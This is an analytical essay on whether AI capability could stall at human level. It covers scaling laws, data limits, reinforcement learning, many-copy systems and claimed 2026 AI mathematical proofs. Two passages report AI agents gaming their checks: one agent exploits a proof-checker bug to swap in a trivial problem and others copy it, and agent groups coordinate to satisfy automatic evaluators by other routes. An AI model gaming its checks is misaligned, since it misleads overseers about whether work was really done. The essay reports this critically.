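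Larger batches would help just as much, but only up to a point. The examples in a batch determine how to adjust the model, and beyond a certain number, called the critical batch size, further examples barely improve the adjustment. The researchers expect this number to grow with the sixth root of the computation used in training, so a million times more computation would allow batches only ten times larger. They also cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches 100 times larger. Under the researchers' more optimistic assumptions about batch size and model shape, the point where chips start to wait moves up by a factor of about 1,000.

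These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and they apply to only one way of training. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often practice on artificial tasks, have started to cost as much as, or more than, the initial training on text. In these later stages, copies of a model can practise separately and exchange results less often, so communication limits probably matter less. Data movement could seriously slow progress within a few years, but it does not set a hard limit on machine intelligence.

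### Many copies at human level

If single systems did stop at human level, operators could still run large numbers of them. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 human-level copies today and spends all its growth in effective compute on running more. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would have

$$1{,}000 \times 10^5 = 100 \text{ million}$$

copies after five years. At fourfold growth, roughly what they expect if spending on hardware stops rising, it would have only about a million. They also cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year, which would give about 10 billion. All three figures assume that a copy doesn't need more computation as models improve, and that developers don't use the new capacity for research or larger training runs.

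Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Companies and research institutes already solve problems that no member could solve alone, and groups of machines would have some advantages over them. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker, without the layers of managers that a human needs. Once one copy had learned a specialized skill, operators could duplicate it as often as needed.

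Coordination is the most obvious difficulty. A group of 100 million copies contains $5 \times 10^{15}$ pairs, far too many for every copy to consult every other. Sandberg describes the same problem in hardware, where doubling the radius of a solid computer gives it 8 times as many processors but 64 times as many pairs of them. To reduce the problem, Zeus has few long links, and human organisations limit who talks to whom. Both solutions mean information takes longer to reach the processors or people that need it.

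In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) adds that copies in different places cannot always act as one. A theorem about distributed computers shows that when a fault cuts some of them off, they must either stop responding or risk acting on inconsistent information. Another shows that a single failure can prevent the rest from agreeing in a finite time. Takahashi concludes that extra copies cannot increase an agent's advantage over its rivals indefinitely. He accepts that groups can often get round these problems if they have time to wait for repairs, so his argument applies mainly to contests that depend on quick reactions, and much less to research projects that last years.

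The comparison with people also makes coordination less of an obstacle, because the groups of experts that a superintelligence has to outperform have meetings, misunderstandings and rivalries too. If 20,000 expert-level copies ran ten times faster than people and worked together about as well as people do, they would roughly reach the output that Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. They would not need perfect coordination or anything close to 100 million copies.

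Identical copies may work together less well than people do, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ copies each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average answer is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

A million copies would reduce the variance to a millionth if their errors were independent, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies could reduce it by more than half. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether groups of similar language models can benefit in the same way. Specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with the same model given different instructions, and most of the groups' gains come from doing many things at once.

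Bad ideas can also spread quickly through such a group. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon adopted the trick. But some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The group was therefore less uniform than the objection assumes, though the protesting agents had no way to stop the cheating.

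Some work cannot be divided at all. If a fraction $s$ of a task has to happen in sequence, $n$ workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

Amdahl's law, which also explains the latency limit on training, limits how much extra copies of an AI can speed up a project. If just 1 percent of the work must be done in sequence, 100 million copies can finish it at most 100 times as fast as one copy. Running each copy faster would shorten the sequential thinking too, but it wouldn't speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial.

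It is unclear how much valuable intellectual work is like this. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent work, including 2026 studies by Ord, by Qi and colleagues and by Tomašev and colleagues, examines how larger groups of agents use more total computation to get results faster. The outcome depends on how easily the task divides and how the group is organised. Nobody yet knows how quickly the benefit grows with more agents, or when it would be better to use the same computation for one larger model.

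The argument from copies is weakest if each copy is only as capable as the median person. A hundred million people of average mathematical ability might not find a proof that required a great mathematician, however well they cooperated. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level systems to be far better than people at many tasks, as current systems already are, which would make a group of them much stronger than a crowd of average people. But for copies to match the best research organisations across nearly all fields, at least some would have to learn to do expert work in each field.

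## Does learning from humans hold a system at human level?

Large language models first learn to predict text written by people. If training only rewards a model for matching people, the model might stop improving once it matches them. That would put a ceiling at human level, even though the physical limits on storage, energy and signal speed are far above what the brain achieves.

### What prediction rewards

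In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, measures how much the real text surprises it:

$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often people write $y$ in that context, and $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, so a perfect predictor reproduces people's mistakes as accurately as their insights. If 60 percent of writers get a sum wrong, the perfect predictor also gets it wrong 60 percent of the time, and a model that always gave the right answer would have a higher loss.

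But this ceiling is above the median person's level, because the model has to match each writer in context, continuing a physics paper as a physicist would and a contract as a lawyer would. A model that did this perfectly would have the abilities of every author in its training data.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. The model sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. The author of a scientific paper only has to report how an experiment turned out, but the model has to predict the result from the description of the method. Human text therefore contains many prediction problems that no human could solve, so a model could still lower its loss by becoming more capable than humans.

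Yudkowsky's argument shows that ability beyond human level still improves prediction, but it doesn't show that models will get far beyond that level. Lines of text that require factoring numbers to predict are rare, and a model usually gains more by learning common patterns. Any ability beyond human level may also stay hidden, because a pure predictor answers a question as a person probably would, even if it has the information to work out a better answer.

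### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can outperform the people it imitates. They took about a billion human games from the chess website Lichess and trained small models of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Three models were trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. None was given the rules or shown a board. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

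The models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data, but only at a low "temperature". This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigns to a human playing it, while near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely move.

Suppose that in some position 40 percent of weak players find the right move and 10 percent choose each of six different blunders. A model trained on their games plays the right move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0 it plays the right move every time, because it picks the most common move, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its expected score is their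 average. At low temperatures it can, either because a single teacher makes random mistakes or because several teachers are good at different things.

In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit probably came from avoiding a few serious blunders.

The model with the 1500 cutoff did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger players' moves varied less, which suggests that their remaining mistakes were more alike. If most players make the same mistake, a model that follows the majority vote will always make it too. The rating system starts every new player at 1500, so the experiment raised weak play to ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Imitation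 with voting can therefore take a system somewhat above the individuals it learned from, which is roughly where the plateau view puts the ceiling.

### Running out of text

Developers may also run out of human text to imitate. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text is worth about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread it. They expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take

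$$6 \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} \times 3 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is close to the $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected chips to start spending much of their time waiting for data to reach them, so both obstacles could slow pretraining at about the same time.

Genewein and colleagues call this obstacle the data wall. They say models are undeniably growing faster than the supply of useful new text. The supply of images and video would last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

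The data wall is a limit on quantity, so a model that hit it would stop at whatever level it had reached, above or below human level. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a shortage would only delay progress until researchers invented methods that need less data, since people already learn from less. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words, a hundred-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens that developers have used to train a single model. This comparison makes a permanent wall unlikely, though it exaggerates how little data a machine could manage with, because people also learn from sight and touch and evolution gave them a brain already suited to the task.

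Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that developers are running out of outside evidence that a text is true. Models can generate endless text, but a new document gives them no reliable information about the world unless something checks it. Ding and Wang want AI agents to learn from commercial supply networks, where the agent's beliefs don't determine whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs marketplaces of this kind, but their argument that evidence is running short doesn't depend on this proposal.

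### Training on generated text

The obvious substitute for human text is text that models write. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality declined over the generations. Rare material disappears first. If a fact has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each document, a sample of a million documents will miss it 37 percent of the time. The next model then cannot learn it, and neither can its successors.

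This decline depends on throwing the original data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human text and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but if the data accumulates, it never exceeds

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

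times the error of the first generation. So generated text need not ruin a model, but unselected text doesn't make it better than its source either.

To improve, the model needs a way to pick out its better work. Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle in which a model uses extra computation on a problem, by reasoning at length or comparing many attempts, and developers then train the next model to give the improved answer directly. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero surpassed human players using this kind of cycle. Simulated worlds are another source of training data, because agents acting in them generate new experience for as long as someone pays for the computing. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data wall may be a friction rather than a fundamental barrier, though they don't rule out a slowdown in the next few years.

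### Rewards that a program can check

The most important selection method today is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In a common version, the size of the adjustment is proportional to

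$$r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the mark for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average mark for all attempts at the problem. Matching a human earns nothing here, so the imitation ceiling is gone. But if every attempt fails, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. It can only build on successes that it already achieves now and then.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models they were made from when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly steer a model towards solutions it could already find, and can make it lose some others.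 Training on a stronger model's output did add new solutions.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in one of the mathematics contests they used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts with correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the advantage of reinforcement learning persisted even with many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

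The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one also matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90 percent of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts:

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If training raises the model's reliability to 99 percent per step, it completes the whole proof more than a third of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. Developers can then train it on longer proofs, where it previously had no successes to learn from. Yue and colleagues seem right about the short training runs of early 2025, but their results don't show that a long series of such improvements would end at human level.

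### How much does a pass mark teach?

The philosopher Toby Ord made a different objection in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token is a small lesson worth up to a few bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single mark. If it succeeds with probability $p$, that mark carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

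bits, which is never more than 1. At a success rate of 1 percent, it is only 0.08 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and an attempt a hundred times longer yields a hundredth of that. Ord estimated that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

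His arithmetic is sound, but bits are an imperfect measure of what training achieves. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns wording and incidental detail, while the grade for a proof concerns exactly what developers want to improve. Knowledge can also be useful without containing new information in this sense. For example, the factors of 8,633 follow from the number itself, but someone who works them out learns something useful. Once a long search has found a proof, later models can be trained on it like any other text. Designers can also provide more frequent feedback, for example by using a program that identifies which step of a proof failed.

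The problem Ord describes slows progress, and it gets worse as tasks get longer. It also suggests why progress could slow down around human level without stopping there. A model can learn what people have already worked out using almost no computation per bit. To go further, it has to make discoveries and test them, so each improvement may need far more computation.

### The abstraction barrier

Reinforcement learning might improve a model's reasoning without getting it past Lerchner's abstraction barrier, leaving it with only human concepts to work with. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. The model would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and they think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity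 or quantum mechanics. If they are right, today's models may be improving rapidly because they are mastering ideas that people already had, and their progress could slow sharply once they have mastered those ideas.

The barrier rests on a philosophical claim that computation can't discover basic new concepts without a conscious agent to connect symbols to physical reality. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computing is a description that such an agent must supply, rather than an intrinsic physical process, so manipulating symbols cannot produce experience. Even if that is true, an unconscious system could still find useful new concepts. A system that groups measurements in a new way and predicts them better has found a concept in the sense that matters here, whether or not it experiences anything.

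In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides discovery into induction, which finds patterns in data, deduction, which derives consequences, and abduction, which invents an explanation. He argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction. His main example is Einstein's general relativity, because Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory, so compressing the available observations wouldn't have led him to it.

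The pre-Newtonian thought experiment is an unfair test, because no person who knew only the science of 1650 could have reached general relativity either. That took many generations of scientists, who built instruments and made observations along the way. A fairer test would be whether a model can take the next step from what is already known. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

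Researchers have begun to build such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including one with 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, and Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. According to *Introducing talkie*, models trained only on text from before 1931 can solve some programming problems in Python, a language from the 1990s, when given a few examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, the model wrote a decoder that shifts them back. This is a small step, but the model's training data contained nothing about computers.

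*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a more direct attempt. Its developers trained a model on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. They report a score of 0.58 on their own test. The score is weak evidence for or against the barrier. The developers chose the puzzles knowing which ones had led to new physics, so they did part of the discovering. But the model was trained on about 700 times less text than the 15 trillion tokens mentioned earlier, so its failures could reflect a lack of training data.

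### The mathematical results of 2026

Much stronger evidence comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a flow that does. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours, and that the system then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, software that checks every logical step of a proof.

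The result covers only a flow that breaks down under an outside force. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but mathematicians care more about what happens without one. It is also somewhat unclear what the system did. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

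On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. Its system extended the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. It also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third result was half of another million-dollar problem, a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. They had checked that the roughly million-line Lean code addresses the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

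On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge claimed to have solved two more prize problems. He and Claude, his company's AI model, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. With Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, he also claimed that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Two Hindustan Times articles disagree about whether outsiders have confirmed the Riemann proof. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real problem, though the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent sure that the proof was right.

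| Result | Developer | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI | Lean accepts a proof that Hansen thinks is valid; it differs from the written paper |
| Kakeya conjecture in any dimension | OpenAI | Output public; no outside confirmation reported |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI | Output public; no outside confirmation reported |
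| Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI | Five physicists accept it; written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Lean accepts it; reports of outside confirmation conflict |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Anthropic and New York University | No outside check; part of the evidence unreleased |

Even if only the Yang–Mills and first Navier–Stokes proofs hold up, they refute a strict imitation ceiling. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, so there was no finished proof to copy, and no vote among existing experts would have produced one. The results also count against a ceiling for single systems. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that having many agents work together contributed less than 10 percent to the Navier–Stokes success, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report based on one in Scientific American. He gave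 more credit to the underlying model and its ability to work on a problem for a long time, but said nobody had run the comparison that would settle this.

The abstraction barrier is harder to test, because a difficult proof doesn't necessarily need a new concept. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. In his view, the machine supplied an enormous amount of skilled work within a human framework. He thinks the unsolved half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is "pretty far off". The Navier–Stokes proof may be more original. IT之家 reports that several groups of experts who studied it say it only superficially resembles the approach of two Spanish mathematicians. Until people understand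 the proof, no one can say whether it contains an important new idea.

All of these results are also deductions from accepted axioms, and they answer questions that people had posed. They fit Zahavy's view that models are mastering deduction, but they don't show whether a model could invent a physical theory. The barrier has become less plausible as a general limit on intelligence, because long proofs usually require a mathematician to define useful intermediate objects. The barrier remains an untested hypothesis for science that starts from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems may have to form concepts directly from sensor data and test them in the physical world, in which case the speed of experiments would limit their progress.

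### Who grades work that no human can judge?

Mathematics suits machines because the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no person understands. Lean confirms only that the code proves the formal statement it was given, so a person still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. Most other work has no equivalent of Lean, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. To keep improving a general system beyond human level, developers need a way to score its work that is fast, covers all kinds of ability and still works when no human can produce or judge the answer, but nobody has such a method.

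Imperfect graders do more damage as tasks get harder. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1 percent of wrong ones. If a model solves half of its problems, about 99 percent of the answers that pass are correct. If it solves one problem in 1,000, the share falls to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 9 \text{ percent}$$

Training would then mostly reward mistakes that the checker misses. Ding and Wang similarly derive that errors in the reward limit how far a system can improve by learning from its own experience.

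A capable system may also look for such errors. Genewein and colleagues report that when groups of AI agents can't reach a goal by ordinary means, the agents regularly coordinate to find another way to satisfy the automatic evaluator. The agents at the simulated mathematics conference described earlier did this by exploiting a bug in the proof checker. People design evaluators for the behaviour they anticipate, so a more inventive system can find more ways round them.

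A system trained on human grading can exceed human level, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. But the graders have to be able to tell better work from worse. If two legal arguments both look flawless to the best lawyers, their preference is no evidence of which is sounder, and a model trained on it will learn to be persuasive instead of right. This is the plateau view's best mechanism, but it applies only in fields where expert approval is the sole test. A system could therefore be far beyond people in mathematics and programming but only slightly better than the best of them at legal argument or political judgment.

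Genewein and colleagues see two ways to extend grading beyond human judgment. AI systems could generate the tests themselves, for example by competing against each other or by having one system set problems for another to solve. However, it is difficult to design a manageable set of such contests that measures general intelligence instead of skill at particular games. Alternatively, developers could score systems on open-ended goals such as scientific progress. For example, they could test whether a drug cures patients even if nobody understands how the system designed it. But such results take years, and each one provides very little information for the work behind it, which is Ord's problem on a much larger scale.

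## Does capability keep rising as computing power grows?

If a ceiling lay just above present systems, extra computing power should already improve their abilities noticeably less than it used to. Whether researchers find such a slowdown depends a good deal on what they measure.

### Scaling laws and irreducible loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

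$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Both are power laws, so multiplying $N$ or $D$ by ten always divides the corresponding term by a fixed factor. The first term, $E$, is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. It reflects the unpredictability of writing, since nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character.

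Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. Their loss uses natural logarithms, so an $E$ of 1.69 means that even a perfect predictor would typically give the actual next token a probability of $e^{-1.69}$, or about 18 percent.

If developers divide a computing budget $C \approx 6ND$ between size and text in the best way, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to

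$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = C^{-0.154}$$

Increasing computation tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.154}$, or 0.70, a 30 percent reduction. The next tenfold increase removes 30 percent of what is left, or 21 percent of the original amount. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computation ($2^{1/0.154}$).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised these figures in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. The corrected fit has an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. With these values, ten times as much computation removes about 34 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times as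 much.

The correction shows that the floor, $E$, is still poorly known. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two fits give similar values for its loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but they put the reducible part at 0.25 and 0.16. The second fit therefore leaves over a third less room for a larger model to improve. Nobody has observed $E$ directly, and every estimate of it comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

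Extending the curve a shorter distance can give accurate predictions. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on larger training runs than those used to fit it, and the predictions became worse as the difference in size grew. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight bend in their own data, which made projections based on small models differ from those based on large ones.

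### Why lower loss doesn't simply mean more ability

The irreducible loss is not a ceiling on intelligence, since even a superintelligence could not predict every word of a novel it was reading for the first time.

A small fall in loss can also come with a large gain in ability. DeepMind gave Chinchilla the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Calculated with the two versions of the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 1 to 3 percent lower than Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

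The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and mastering it raises the model's probability for the right token from 1 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 90$, or 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045, too little to see on a chart. The average might fall much more if the model just got better at guessing wording. Success on long tasks can also rise abruptly when each step becomes slightly more reliable, as with the 100-step proof described earlier. So a smooth loss curve gives developers little idea of which abilities the next model will have.

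### Steady progress from multiplying inputs

To study ability more directly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 tests. Any one test is too hard for early models or too easy for later ones, so the researchers linked the tests through the models that had taken several of them. They assumed that model $m$ scores

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

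on test $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the test, $\alpha_b$ is a slope and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit uses no information about dates or computing power, so any trend in either comes from the scores.

Within three families of Llama models, each trained by a single method, every tenfold increase in training computation raised capability by roughly the same amount, about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

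This is the logarithmic case described earlier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, that growth would add about 0.23 units a year, and better algorithms would add the other 0.3 or so. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, progress would slow to a little over half its current rate. This split is very uncertain because the three Llama families gave quite different slopes. Ho and colleagues' range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

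Steady gains in capability have therefore required inputs to keep multiplying, though not at an increasing rate. If the largest training run keeps growing fourfold each year, in three years it will be 64 times as large as today's. Even if a run that size would increase capability, it's uncertain whether anyone will pay for it.

### Reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to find out how its benefits grow. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The share of successful attempts, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

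$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the upper limit, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. The researchers report a $B$ of about 2 for their best method, so using ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 99 percent of the possible gain. In their largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000.

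Engineering choices could change the limit substantially. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes that raised it substantially were a different formula for turning marks into adjustments, larger batches, dropping problems the model had already mastered, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Using a larger model also raised it substantially, and the researchers' largest model passed the small model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Other choices, such as how to average the marks, mostly affected how quickly a model reached its limit.

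The changes partly substitute for each other. Once the researchers had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them made little difference to the limit, and even the 32-bit numbers no longer mattered much for the small model. Still, a mismatch between rounding errors in two parts of the software had made training level off at 0.52, and a team that saw this could easily have concluded that the model had reached its natural limit.

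Any such curve has an upper limit, because a success rate can't exceed 1. Khatri and colleagues also say that each curve holds only for a fixed model and set of training problems. The curve shows that practising the same problems stops helping, which is true of people too. Developers get a new curve when they change the model or find harder problems.

The limit is also hard to detect in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which the score rises without limit as the logarithm of computation increases. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because scores usually level off only at more computation than most training budgets allow. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable in programming and planning.

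The strongest evidence for a coming slowdown may be how little reinforcement learning developers used at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model with only 3.75 percent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on o1. Starting from 3.75 percent, two tenfold increases would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the computation used for pretraining. Since later training stages already use as much computation as pretraining or more at some laboratories, most of the expansion that added little to total computation is probably over. Developers can now expand reinforcement learning only about as fast as their total computing budget, so some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have been a one-time gain.

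### The record to late 2026

The main capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had shown no such slowdown by September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produces the index using Ho and colleagues' method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with every other model placed relative to those two.

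| Model | Release | Index score | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch's trend line for the best models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pace hardly changed over that time, at about 15 points a year both from o1-mini, the first model in the series, to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No model released in July beat Claude Fable 5, but Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167, a rise of roughly 16 points a year since GPT-5.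 Ho and colleagues extended the trend in late 2025 at 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on this index, so progress has run slightly ahead of their forecast.

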